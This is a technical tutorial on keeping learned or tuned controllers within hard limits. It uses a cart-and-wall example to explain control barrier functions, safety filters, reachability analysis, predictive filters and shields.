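# Safety guarantees when controller parameters are tuned by learning: hard constraints, safety filters and control barrier functions

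## Controllers, their tunable parameters and hard limits

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by measuring its behavior and adjusting its inputs, as a car's cruise control or a drone's flight program does. Nearly every controller has parameters, numbers that somebody has to choose, such as how strongly it reacts to an error or how much distance it keeps from a limit. Engineers have long set these by hand, but learning algorithms now set many of them, either before the machine goes into service or while it runs. Control theory, the mathematics of such systems, offers several ways to prove that a machine will stay within hard limits, which it must never cross. Each proof relies on assumptions that a learning algorithm can violate by changing the parameters.

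### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart runs on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its distance from the wall is p, in metres, and its velocity is v, which is negative when the cart moves towards the wall. A motor can give the cart any acceleration u between −5 and +5 m/s². The cart must not go through the wall, so p ≥ 0 must hold at all times. In control theory, the cart is called the plant, the pair (p, v) is its state and u is its input. The position p changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u.

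A feedback controller computes the input from the measured state. To park the cart half a metre from the wall, an engineer might write

u = −k_p · (p − 0.5) − k_d · v

The first term pulls the cart towards its target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. The multipliers k_p and k_d, called gains, are the parameters to choose. This formula is the nominal controller, which is designed for the task and does not account for the wall.

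A cart that has not yet reached the wall may already be unable to stop in time. Under full braking it needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop, or 0.9 m at 3 m/s. If the cart is 0.5 m from the wall at that speed, it satisfies p ≥ 0 but will hit the wall at 2 m/s or more, whatever the controller does. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem for a car in a bend in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. After a fraction of a second at the wrong steering angle, the car is still on the road but may no longer be able to avoid running off it.

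*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) shows in simulation how much this matters in practice. The robot moved like the cart, but in two dimensions, with the same acceleration limit of 5 m/s² and ten round obstacles in a space of 10 by 10 m. Its controller had to keep the robot's predicted position clear of obstacles two time steps of 0.01 s ahead. The robot collided in 87 to 93 percent of trials, with 100 trials at each of five speed limits. The controller always found an input that satisfied its rule, but the rule covered too short a time to prevent collisions. A robot whose velocity the controller could set directly, and which could therefore stop instantly, never collided under the same kind of rule.

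So the set to protect is smaller than p ≥ 0. It contains the states in front of the wall where the cart is standing still or moving away, and those where it is approaching with p ≥ v²/10. If an approaching cart is on the edge of this set, where p = v²/10, and brakes fully, p decreases at the rate v and v²/10 decreases at the rate 2v·5/10, which is also v. The two therefore stay equal, and the cart comes to rest just as it touches the wall. If it brakes any less, p falls faster than v²/10 and a collision becomes unavoidable.

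A set is forward invariant if the controlled system never leaves it once inside. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that starts in such a set stays safe if the set lies entirely within the limits. A 5 m/s² motor cannot make the set p ≥ 0 forward invariant. It can do so for the smaller set, provided something makes the cart brake at that set's edge. A control barrier function is one way to write this requirement as a condition on the input.

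### Why a stable controller can still hit the wall

The classical guarantee in control theory is stability. A stable system stays near its target if it starts near it, and in the stronger sense of the word it also converges to the target. For the cart, every pair of positive gains gives stability in the stronger sense. The proof uses an energy-like quantity,

E = ½v² + ½k_p · (p − 0.5)²

which changes at the rate −k_d·v² as long as the motor stays within its limit, and so never rises. Control theorists call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The proof goes through just as well if there is no wall.

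With k_p = 1 and k_d = 0.4, the cart, released from rest 2 m from the wall, overshoots its target by 0.79 m, which puts it 0.29 m behind the wall. In the model, which ignores the wall, it then settles at 0.5 m. With k_d = 2 it approaches the target slowly and never passes it. For the same start and k_p, the cart avoids hitting the wall only if k_d is above about 0.66.

Even k_d = 2 is not safe in general. If the cart starts 1 m from the wall and is moving towards it at 2.5 m/s, full braking can stop it in 0.625 m, so the state is recoverable. With these gains, though, the controller brakes too gently and the cart goes 7 cm into the wall.

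### Hard constraints and penalties

The rule p ≥ 0 is a hard constraint, so no improvement in speed or comfort makes a breach acceptable. With a penalty, such an improvement can outweigh a breach. For example, a scoring rule might deduct one point for every second the cart takes and ten points for every metre it goes behind the wall. A setting that saves a second but ends up 5 cm behind the wall would then score half a point higher than one that stays in front of it.

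Raising the penalty for violating a constraint helps. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever some solution satisfies that constraint. But someone has to know how large the penalty must be, and a search over controller gains is often not convex. Another common formulation, especially in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), caps the expected total of violations. A controller can stay under this cap and still have a rare bad crash, because the crash is averaged with many clean runs.

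*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends penalties for exploration in simulation and for limits that express a preference, and reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic. Hard constraints need an accurate model and tend to make the machine cautious. But a system trained with penalties alone is at best what Kim calls "safety-informed", because another term in the score can always outweigh the penalty.

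### What tuning is

Tuning means choosing a controller's parameters without changing its structure. An engineer tuning by hand changes a gain, watches the machine and changes the gain again. The textbook chapter *Controller Design* describes such direct experiments on the process as a long-standing alternative to design from a mathematical model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as finding the parameters θ with the lowest expected cost, where the cost J(θ) of each run is computed from the machine's recorded motion. Bayesian optimisation, the method the paper surveys, fits a statistical model to the costs observed so far and uses it to pick the next trial.

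Tuning by learning can be quick. Schoellig and colleagues tuned one gain of a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and came close to the best value after five iterations, with 30 seconds of data from each trial. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies on real hardware, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters.

However, the search optimizes only what the cost function measures. According to the same survey, if the cost counts only energy, the best solution is to set all gains to zero. The cart would then coast into the wall without braking. The search also tries bad settings along the way. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) reports that many candidate gains in robotics lead to instability, violent overshoot or a motor stuck at its limit. A search on a real machine has to run each setting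 to evaluate it, so bad settings are a safety problem even if the search later rejects them.

Parameters can also keep changing while the machine works. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes adaptive control as adjusting the controller online when engineers know the form of the equations but not every number in them. The mass of a load on the cart could be one of the unknown numbers.

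*Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) uses a neural network that takes in six signals at each time step and outputs six new gains for two PID controllers, one for steering and one for speed. (A PID controller reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.) The design keeps each gain within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for steering. These limits are sensible, but they do not by themselves restrict where the robot swims.

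Even choosing the permitted ranges for control parameters is hard. Drone flight programs have hundreds of these parameters, and a wrong configuration can push the drone off course or crash it. The programs check the configuration before take-off, but the permitted ranges can themselves have bugs, which are the subject of *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021). Finding these bugs by trying every value is slow.

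### Where learning acts

What a tuner can do to safety depends on which part of the system it changes.

The arrangement that best tolerates poor parameter choices lets learning tune only the nominal controller and puts a fixed safety filter between that controller and the motor. A filter for the cart could pass every input through until an approaching cart reaches p = v²/10, and then brake fully. A tuner can try k_d = 0.4 from 2 m away without driving the cart into the wall, because the argument about the edge of the safe set doesn't involve the gains. This independence is the main attraction of filters. Wabersich and colleagues allow the incoming signal to come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human operator.

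Learning may instead set the filter's own parameters. Suppose the filter starts to brake at a distance p = c·v² from the wall, and a tuner chooses c, whose smallest safe value is 0.1. A smaller c lets the cart brake later and arrive sooner, so a tuner that optimizes arrival time can push c below 0.1. With c = 0.08, a cart at 3 m/s starts to brake 0.72 m from the wall and hits it at about 1.3 m/s.

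Finally, learning may supply the plant model or the certificate, which is the function or set that the safety proof relies on. Suppose a model fitted to dry-track data gives a braking limit of 5 m/s², but the track is now wet and allows only 4 m/s². The filter starts braking 0.9 m from the wall, as designed, and the cart again hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The gains and c are unchanged. The error is in the braking limit that the proof assumes, so retuning the nominal controller will not fix it.

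Brunke and colleagues distinguish only between data that updates the control policy and data that updates the safety filter. The second category is worth splitting further, because a bad value of c and a bad model of the brakes can cause the same crash but need different remedies.

### How strong a safety claim is

Some claims are proved for every state in a given set, and the cart allows a small proof of this kind. With k_p fixed at 1, the proof covers the states with v² + (p − 0.5)² ≤ 0.25, which is the same as E ≤ 0.125. Since E never rises, a cart that starts in this set stays within half a metre of its target and so never passes the wall. This holds for any k_d between 0 and 9.9, even if a tuner keeps changing k_d during the run. Above about 9.95, the commanded value could exceed what the motor can deliver. The set of states from which a proof guarantees safety is called the certified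 set. Here it is tiny and leaves out even a cart standing still 2 m from the wall, which is in no danger. The proof also depends on the equations of motion being right. Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that go into the problem.

A weaker claim is that the constraint holds with some stated probability, say 99 percent. In the formulation of Brunke and colleagues, this probability applies to each time step separately. If a controller runs at 100 steps per second and failures at different steps are independent, 99 percent per step gives only a 37 percent chance of getting through one second without a violation. Failures on a real machine may well cluster, which would improve the odds, but the formulation does not guarantee that.

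A record of tests is the weakest evidence of safety. If 100 trials end without a collision, the true collision rate could still be close to 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and that figure applies only to starts like those tested. The gains k_p = 1 and k_d = 2 would pass any number of simulated trials from rest at 2 m, but they fail from 1 m at 2.5 m/s. Kim notes that unless someone has proved invariance, a system can succeed a million times and fail on the next run. Kim reads the simulations above the same way: a collision shows that a setting is invalid under the test conditions, but 100 trials without one do not show that it is valid.

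## Control barrier functions: the safety theorem and its conditions

The cart stays in front of its wall by braking fully wherever p = v²/10, which is one edge of the safe set. Such rules can strain a machine because they do nothing until the last moment and then take over completely. Wabersich and colleagues simulated one on a pendulum with a weak motor, and the torque chattered near the edge of the safe set. A control barrier function replaces the rule at the edge with a milder condition throughout the safe set, so the machine slows down as it nears the limit.

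### The barrier condition and the theorem

The theory covers plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f describes how the state x moves without any input, and g describes what the input adds. The input must come from a set U of values that the actuators can deliver. For the cart, f = (v, 0), g = (0, 1) and U is the interval from −5 to +5 m/s². The designer picks a differentiable function h, and the safe set C consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. Along any motion, h changes at the rate

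dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u

The first term is the change in h at zero input, and the second is the input's contribution. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if, at every state in a region D that contains C, some input in U achieves

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is a class-K function, meaning it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is the barrier gain. With this choice, h is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the set, where it is large, but not at the edge, where h = 0.

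Older versions of the condition required that h never decrease anywhere in C. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) object in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that this is far too strict, because it also makes every superlevel set of h inside C invariant. If h were a cart's distance from a wall, for example, the cart could never move closer to the wall.

Besides the inequality, the theorem in the 2019 paper requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the edge of C and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the state. Under these conditions, if h is a control barrier function, every controller that satisfies the inequality throughout D makes C forward invariant.

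For α(h) = γh the proof takes two lines. Suppose dh/dt ≥ −γh along the whole motion. Then

d/dt [h·e^(γt)] = (dh/dt + γh)·e^(γt) ≥ 0

so the product h·e^(γt) never drops below its starting value h(0), and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)

A system that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 at all later times. With γ = 2 per second, h can fall by at most 86 percent in one second, and if it starts positive, it never reaches zero.

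For a general α, the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues relies on Nagumo's theorem, a result from the 1940s. By this theorem, a set is forward invariant exactly when the motion at its edge never points outward. At the edge, the barrier condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, which is equivalent to Nagumo's condition only if the gradient of h is not zero there. For example, suppose a point moves left at 1 m/s and h = x³. At x = 0, h changes at the rate −3x² = 0, so the barrier condition holds at the edge, but the point still leaves the set. With α(h) = 3h^(2/3), the barrier condition holds for all x ≥ 0. The 2016 paper left out the gradient condition, which the 2019 paper added.

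Ames and colleagues also state a converse. If C is closed and bounded, the gradient condition holds, and some controller keeps the system in C, then h satisfies the barrier condition on C for some α. So in principle, requiring the barrier condition does not exclude any set that meets these assumptions. But the converse does not specify α, and a fixed multiple of h may not work.

### Why the distance to the wall is not enough

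With the obvious choice for the cart, h = p, the motor command cannot affect whether the barrier condition holds at a given instant. The rate of change of h is v, so the condition is v ≥ −γp, which depends only on the current state. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that follows another at a safe distance. The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears, which is two for the cart and the wall.

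The remedy is to treat the condition v ≥ −γp as a new constraint and apply the barrier condition to that. Let ψ = v + γp. Its rate of change is u + γv, which does contain the input. Requiring dψ/dt ≥ −γψ gives

u ≥ −2γv − γ²p

The earlier proof now applies twice. The inequality keeps ψ ≥ 0, so p decreases at a rate of at most γp, which keeps p ≥ 0. The certified set contains the states with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −γp. Xiao and Belta extend the argument to any number of differentiations, with a separate class-K function at each step, and call the result a high-order control barrier function.

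The cart must start inside the certified set, so if it is approaching the wall when the controller takes over, γ must be at least the value of |v|/p at that moment. Xiao and Belta point out that no choice of functions helps in extreme cases, such as starting at the wall with a velocity towards it.

The barrier condition can also be impossible to satisfy at states where the multiplier of the input is zero, because the input has no effect on the condition there. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) contains an example in which the multiplier is zero at one value of the state and no class-K functions satisfy the high-order condition. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) relaxes the usual requirement that the multiplier be nonzero everywhere, but the plant's own dynamics must still satisfy the barrier condition wherever it is zero.

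### How large a gain the cart allows

None of this has used the motor's limit of 5 m/s². In the certified set, an approaching cart has p ≥ |v|/γ, so the braking that the condition requires is at most

2γ|v| − γ²·(|v|/γ) = γ|v|

and on the edge of the set it is exactly that. The motor can always deliver it only if γ times the cart's top speed towards the wall is at most 5. Something must also enforce that top speed, for example a second rule that forbids further acceleration towards the wall once the cart has reached it. Both rules set a minimum for u, so they cannot conflict.

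At a top speed of 3 m/s, the largest valid gain is about 1.67. The safety guarantee then holds, but it requires more clearance than full braking needs. At 3 m/s the certified set requires 1.8 m, while braking needs 0.9 m. At 1 m/s it requires 0.6 m, while braking needs 0.1 m.

A larger gain lets the cart get closer to the wall but can break the guarantee. Suppose γ = 4 and the cart is 0.6 m from the wall, approaching at 2.4 m/s. Full braking would stop it after 0.576 m, just short of the wall. This state lies on the edge of the supposed safe set, where the condition requires 9.6 m/s² of braking. If the controller applies as much of that as the motor can deliver, it brakes fully for about 0.32 s. The required braking then drops below 5 m/s², the controller eases off, and the cart hits the wall at 0.2 m/s. When γ times the speed exceeds 10 m/s², the edge of the set even contains states from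 which full braking cannot prevent a collision.

For this reason, Kim distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is any differentiable function h whose set h ≥ 0 lies within the limits. It becomes valid once someone has shown that an allowed input satisfies the barrier condition at every state in that set. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) write in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that a candidate needs a suitable class-K function to become a barrier function. The distance p, used with the high-order condition, is valid up to 3 m/s with γ = 1.5 but remains only a candidate with γ = 4. The bound of 5 applies to a flat wall and one direction of motion. In Kim's two-dimensional tests with round obstacles, some settings that satisfy this bound still produced collisions.

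Sometimes no constant gain γ works. A cart that is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 2.5 m/s can still stop, but the certified set includes this state only if γ is at least 2.5, and the motor's limits keep γ to at most 2.

### Input limits

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) notes that, without input limits, every candidate whose rate of change depends on the input throughout the region is a control barrier function. The condition may require 500 m/s² of braking and still be satisfied. Real motors have input limits, so a candidate that passes this test may not be a valid control barrier function for them. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues describe designing barrier functions for constraints of higher relative degree under input limits as an open question.

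One answer is a better h. Ames and colleagues start from an evasive maneuver, follow the motion it produces, and define h as the smallest margin that occurs along the way. For the cart, the natural maneuver is full braking and the margin is p. The smallest distance it reaches is

h = p − v²/10 when the cart approaches, and h = p otherwise

With u = 5, this h stays constant while the cart approaches, so the barrier condition holds for every positive γ and every speed. Its safe set is exactly the states from which the cart can stop, including the 2.5 m/s start where the constant gains failed. Such a formula rarely exists for larger plants. The computer then has to simulate the maneuver and work out how the result changes with each state variable, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows.

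Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, shrink the safe set instead. They consider a single state that obeys dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the limit x ≤ 2. At x = 2 the state rises at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does, so the set x ≤ 2 cannot be invariant. Their method defines a new function,

b₁(x) = the smallest value of dh/dt + α₀(h(x)) over all allowed inputs

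and keeps only the states where b₁ is not negative. In those states even the worst allowed input satisfies the original condition, so a controller that keeps b₁ ≥ 0 also keeps h ≥ 0. If no input can maintain b₁ ≥ 0, the designer repeats the step with b₁ in place of h.

The validity of the result also depends on the function α₀ here. With h = 2 − x and α₀(h) = 2h, the smaller set is x ≤ 1, and the input u = −1 is just enough to keep the state inside it. With α₀(h) = h, the set shrinks to x ≤ 0.5, which is safe but unnecessarily excludes the states between 0.5 and 1. With α₀(h) = 3h, the set is x ≤ 1.25, and at x = 1.25 the state rises out of the set even under u = −1.

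Agrawal and Panagou also treat a car that must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed and can brake at no more than a quarter of gravitational acceleration. If drag is ignored, a car already at the minimum gap can keep to this rule only while it closes on the car ahead at 4.4 m/s or less, so they construct a smaller set for it. The high-order construction is a special case of theirs, because taking the worst input has no effect as long as the input does not appear in dh/dt.

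In *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) express the input limits as barrier functions. They give the controller internal dynamics, so that the input becomes part of the state, and then use a smooth approximation of the minimum to combine all the barrier functions into one.

### A continuous control law

Safety can fail without the required Lipschitz continuity. For example, when the cart is at rest against the wall and h = p − v²/10, dh/dt is zero for every input. The barrier condition therefore permits full power towards the wall, which immediately drives the cart behind it.

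The theorem excludes this controller because of the braking required at nearby states. A cart moving towards the wall on the edge p = v²/10 must brake fully, however slowly it moves, so a continuous controller must also command u = 5 when the cart is at rest against the wall. A controller that jumps from full braking to full power satisfies the inequality at every safe state but still fails.

Many controllers find their input by solving a small optimization problem at each step. Kim warns that the solution can jump when a different constraint becomes active, or because of rounding and solver tolerances. Researchers usually respond by proving continuity for the particular problem, as the 2016 paper does for its own controller.

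Even with a continuous controller, the theorem guarantees safety only while the equations have a solution. Ames and colleagues point out in the same paper that the barrier condition does not ensure that a solution exists for all time. Solutions of dx/dt = x², for example, can go to infinity in finite time.

### Known dynamics

Since f and g appear in the barrier condition, an error in either directly affects the computed input. The condition partly compensates for such errors because it also applies outside C, where h is negative and −γh is positive, so it forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because the controller pushes the system back after noise or a modeling error has carried it out of C. But a system that has left C has already violated a hard constraint.

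To see how large such an excursion can be, suppose the cart's track slopes slightly towards the wall, adding 0.5 m/s² in that direction, while the model assumes a level track. If the motor delivers everything the high-order condition requires, the condition guarantees only p ≥ −0.5/γ². The cart can then end up 18 cm past the wall with γ = 1.67, or half a metre past it with γ = 1. A larger gain therefore reduces the harm from an unmodeled push, but weak brakes call for a small one.

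If the designer knows a bound on the push, adding it to the required input restores the guarantee. The motor must then cover γ times the top speed plus 0.5, which lowers the largest valid gain at 3 m/s from 1.67 to 1.5. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) develops the theory for disturbances that enter through the input. This fixed allowance requires a known bound, and a plant that changes during operation needs other methods.

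### Exact measurement

The barrier condition uses the true state, but a controller has only measurements of it. Wabersich and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller can measure the state directly and continuously.

Suppose the cart's sensors can be off by 5 cm in position and 0.1 m/s in velocity. The computed value of the required input −2γv − γ²p can then be too low by up to 0.2γ + 0.05γ². Adding this amount as a margin makes the command sufficient for every state consistent with the reading. But the computed value can also be too high by the same amount, so the motor must be able to deliver twice the margin on top of γ times the top speed. On a level track at 3 m/s, the largest valid gain falls to about 1.4.

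Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build protection against wrong state estimates into the barrier function. They combine this function with backup sets, which are used to construct a set that the controller can keep invariant. They tried the method in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its state from an onboard stereo camera.

Their approach does not cover the case where the size of the estimation error is unknown. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a version that can be designed without knowing it. This is useful, but safety still depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the position reading could be off by several metres, no controller could tell a cart at the wall from one in the middle of the track.

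### Continuous time

A digital controller reads the state every T seconds and holds its command in between, while the cart keeps moving. Suppose the rule "brake fully at p = v²/10" runs ten times per second and the cart approaches at 3 m/s. If a reading comes just before the cart reaches this braking point, the cart travels another 30 cm before the next reading and hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. At 100 readings per second, it travels only 3 cm between readings but still hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s.

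Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, confirm that meeting the barrier condition only at the sampling times is not sufficient for safety. They impose a stricter condition at each sample, with a margin that covers any change in the barrier condition before the next one. A simple margin is the greatest distance the state can travel in the T seconds between samples, multiplied by a bound on how much the barrier condition can change per unit of distance. This margin is sufficient for safety but pessimistic.

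Their third method uses the curvature of h over time. Let η be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can itself fall while the input stays fixed. At each sample, the controller must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −c·h + ½·T·η, with c no larger than 1/T

At a time τ after the sample, h is at least h₀ + τ·(dh/dt) − ½ητ², where h₀ and dh/dt are the values at the sample. Inserting the condition gives

h ≥ (1 − cτ)·h₀ + ½·η·τ·(T − τ)

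and neither term is negative for τ between 0 and T. So h stays non-negative for the whole interval, including between samples. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half the simple one. In their simulations of obstacle avoidance by a wheeled robot and of turning a spacecraft, the new conditions let the controllers finish tasks at which the earlier ones failed.

For the cart, we can apply this to ψ = v + γp. While the input is fixed, dψ/dt falls no faster than 5γ per second, so the margin is 2.5γT. The gain γ is valid if γ·(top speed + 2.5T) ≤ 5. At a top speed of 3 m/s, γ can be at most 1.54 with 10 samples per second and 1.65 with 100.

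Allowing for the slope, the sensor errors and a rate of ten samples per second together reduces the largest valid gain to about 1.2. The certified set then requires 2.5 m of clearance at 3 m/s, while full braking on the slope takes 1 m.

Other sampled versions have different tradeoffs. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that if the error from holding the input is small enough, the system stays in a slightly enlarged set. This permits small violations, so the designer would first have to move the nominal edge inward to enforce a hard limit. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares h at the beginning and end of each sampling period and adds a margin proportional to T. It needs no relative degree because an input held for a whole period changes the cart's position by uT²/2. However, that change is only 2.5 cm at full power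 and T = 0.1 s, and the definition still requires a suitable input at every state. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers the case where the command also arrives late, and *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) extends sampled conditions to high-order constraints.

### Guarantees that assume a safe controller

Kim accepts the theorem but objects to how people use it. Kim argues that many published safety guarantees rest on the unchecked assumption that h is a control barrier function. Such a guarantee amounts to the statement that if some controller keeps the system in C, then the system stays in C under that controller, which is correct but worthless. Kim gives the example of the cart at the wall, moving towards it at the speed of light, which is safe under this assumption.

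The flawed argument typically begins with a theorem for general plants, then enforces the barrier condition for a function taken from geometry, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared radius. The demonstration uses a robot model that has no inertia and whose velocity the controller sets directly. At zero input the robot stands still, so there is always an allowed input that keeps it out of a fixed obstacle. Kim calls a plant passively safe if it stays in the safe set without any input.

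Kim's tests show that success on such a plant proves little. In 100 trials per setting, the point robot without inertia and a three-link arm with directly commanded joint speeds never collided, whether they used a barrier function with gains from 1 to 5 or a naive constraint that only required the next predicted position to be clear. The barrier function therefore could not reduce collisions any further. On a robot with inertia, the naive constraint led to the collision rates of 87 to 93 percent mentioned earlier.

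That comparison puts the naive constraint at a disadvantage, because it covered only the next 0.02 s, while the robot needs 0.2 s to stop from 1 m/s. A constraint that covered the whole stopping time might do far better. But the rates support Kim's narrower claim that a clean record without inertia is little evidence of safety for a robot with inertia.

Moving obstacles can make even a robot without inertia unsafe, because standing still no longer protects it. Kim tested such a robot among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 episodes per setting. A learned controller collided in 19.4 percent of episodes on its own and in 10.8 percent when a barrier condition corrected its commands. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to multiple constraints that can conflict under the input limits and to errors from running in discrete steps.

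Barrier functions are not inherently circular, despite the critique. For the cart with h = p − v²/10, a short calculation shows that full braking satisfies the condition at every state in C, without assuming a safe controller. The calculation depends on h, the motor's limit, the equations of motion and, for most barrier functions, γ, so changing any of these means repeating it.

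## Safety filters: correcting a tuned controller's input

A safety filter between the nominal controller and the motor can enforce the barrier condition. It receives the measured state and the nominal controller's proposed input, and sends the motor the closest input that satisfies the condition.

### The nearest safe input

Let u_nom be the proposed input. The filter chooses the input u in U that solves

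minimize ‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly. With a single constraint and no input limits, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, write the solution in terms of the slack that the proposal leaves in the barrier condition:

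η = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u_nom + α(h(x))

If η ≥ 0, the filter passes u_nom. Otherwise it applies

u = u_nom − η·(L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖²

which is the smallest change that brings the slack back to zero.

The cart's constraint is the high-order condition u ≥ −2γv − γ²p. With γ = 1.5, which is valid up to 3 m/s, a cart 1.5 m from the wall and approaching it at 2 m/s needs u ≥ 6 − 3.375 = 2.625. With k_p = 1 and k_d = 0.4, the nominal controller outputs −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, a slight acceleration towards the wall. The slack is −2.825, so the filter raises the input to 2.625 m/s² of braking. With k_d = 2, the nominal controller outputs 3 m/s² of braking, which already satisfies the condition, so the filter doesn't change it.

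Starting from rest at 2 m, the cart previously ended up behind the wall with k_d = 0.4. It now comes no closer than 14 cm to the wall and then settles at its target.

### Why the tuner needs no proof

If the filter is valid, every setting of the nominal controller is safe. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems that move in discrete steps. The proof uses a function Q(x, u) of the state x and the input u, and a safe set S. Every state in S has at least one allowed input with Q ≤ 0, and every such input leads to another state in S. Starting in S, a filter that admits only inputs with Q ≤ 0 can therefore always find one, and the state never leaves S. The nominal controller appears only in the filter's cost, so it affects only which safe input the filter picks.

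With a safety filter in place, a tuner can try any gains, change them mid-run or replace the whole formula with a neural network. In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a training procedure on this separation of safety from performance. They first learn the safety function, then optimize performance subject to the safety constraint.

On the cart, γ = 1.5 is valid only up to 3 m/s. If the nominal controller enforces that speed limit, a tuner can break it by raising k_p, so the filter itself has to enforce the limit.

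The choice of h also matters when the cart is at rest against the wall. With h = p − v²/10, the program would then pass full power towards the wall, a case that the theorem's continuity requirement excludes. A controller with sensible gains would never request this, but a tuner might try gains that do. Wabersich and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, at every state, some allowed input satisfy the barrier condition with a margin. The high-order condition also prevents the problem, because it requires u ≥ 0 at that state.

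### Reachability, predictive filters and shields

Finding a valid h is the hard part of a barrier program, and three other designs get their safe set in different ways.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. For each starting state it asks how large the smallest future safety margin can be if the controller does its best:

V(x) = the maximum, over all allowed input signals, of the lowest margin along the motion

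The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the system can stay safe. For the cart, full braking is the best choice, so V is the barrier function built earlier from that maneuver. A reachability filter passes every command until V falls to a small threshold ε, then applies the input that raises V fastest.

V usually has no formula, so a computer has to solve a partial differential equation for it on a grid of states. Wabersich and colleagues did this for a pendulum with two state variables, on a grid of 101 by 201 points, in about a minute on a laptop. At 100 points per variable, a system with six variables would need a trillion points. The filter can also chatter, because it switches abruptly at the threshold.

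A predictive filter plans ahead at each step instead of computing its safe set explicitly. It searches for a sequence of N inputs that starts as close as possible to the proposed input, respects all limits and brings the system into a small final set where it can stay safe forever. The filter applies the first input and then plans again. If the new search finds nothing better, the filter can use the rest of the old plan, extended by one input that keeps the system in the final set. So if the model is exact, a filter that starts with a plan always has one.

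For the cart, the final set could be all states at rest in front of the wall. With steps of 0.05 s, each step of full braking removes 0.25 m/s, so a two-step plan can certify speeds only up to 0.5 m/s, while a 20-step plan can certify speeds up to 5 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues saw the same effect on the pendulum, where the filter with N = 20 had the largest safe set of the filters they compared and the one with N = 2 interfered most. The N = 20 filter needed several orders of magnitude more online computation than the other filters. A disturbance can also push the system to a state with no valid plan. A common remedy is to let the optimizer violate the limits at a penalty, which gives up the hard guarantee at that state.

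Shields do the same job for systems with finitely many states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. An algorithm computes the states from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the game in those states.

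The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow. This limit was computed from the game, not programmed by hand. The game had 602 states, and turning it into a shield took less than a second.

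Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. But the shield guarantees safety only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

| Design | Before operation | During operation | Guarantee | Main cost |
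|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier program | Find h and prove it valid | One small quadratic program | Invariance of the set h ≥ 0 | Finding h; often a small safe set |
| Reachability filter | Solve for V on a grid | Look up V, switch at the threshold | The largest possible safe set, up to grid error | Grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
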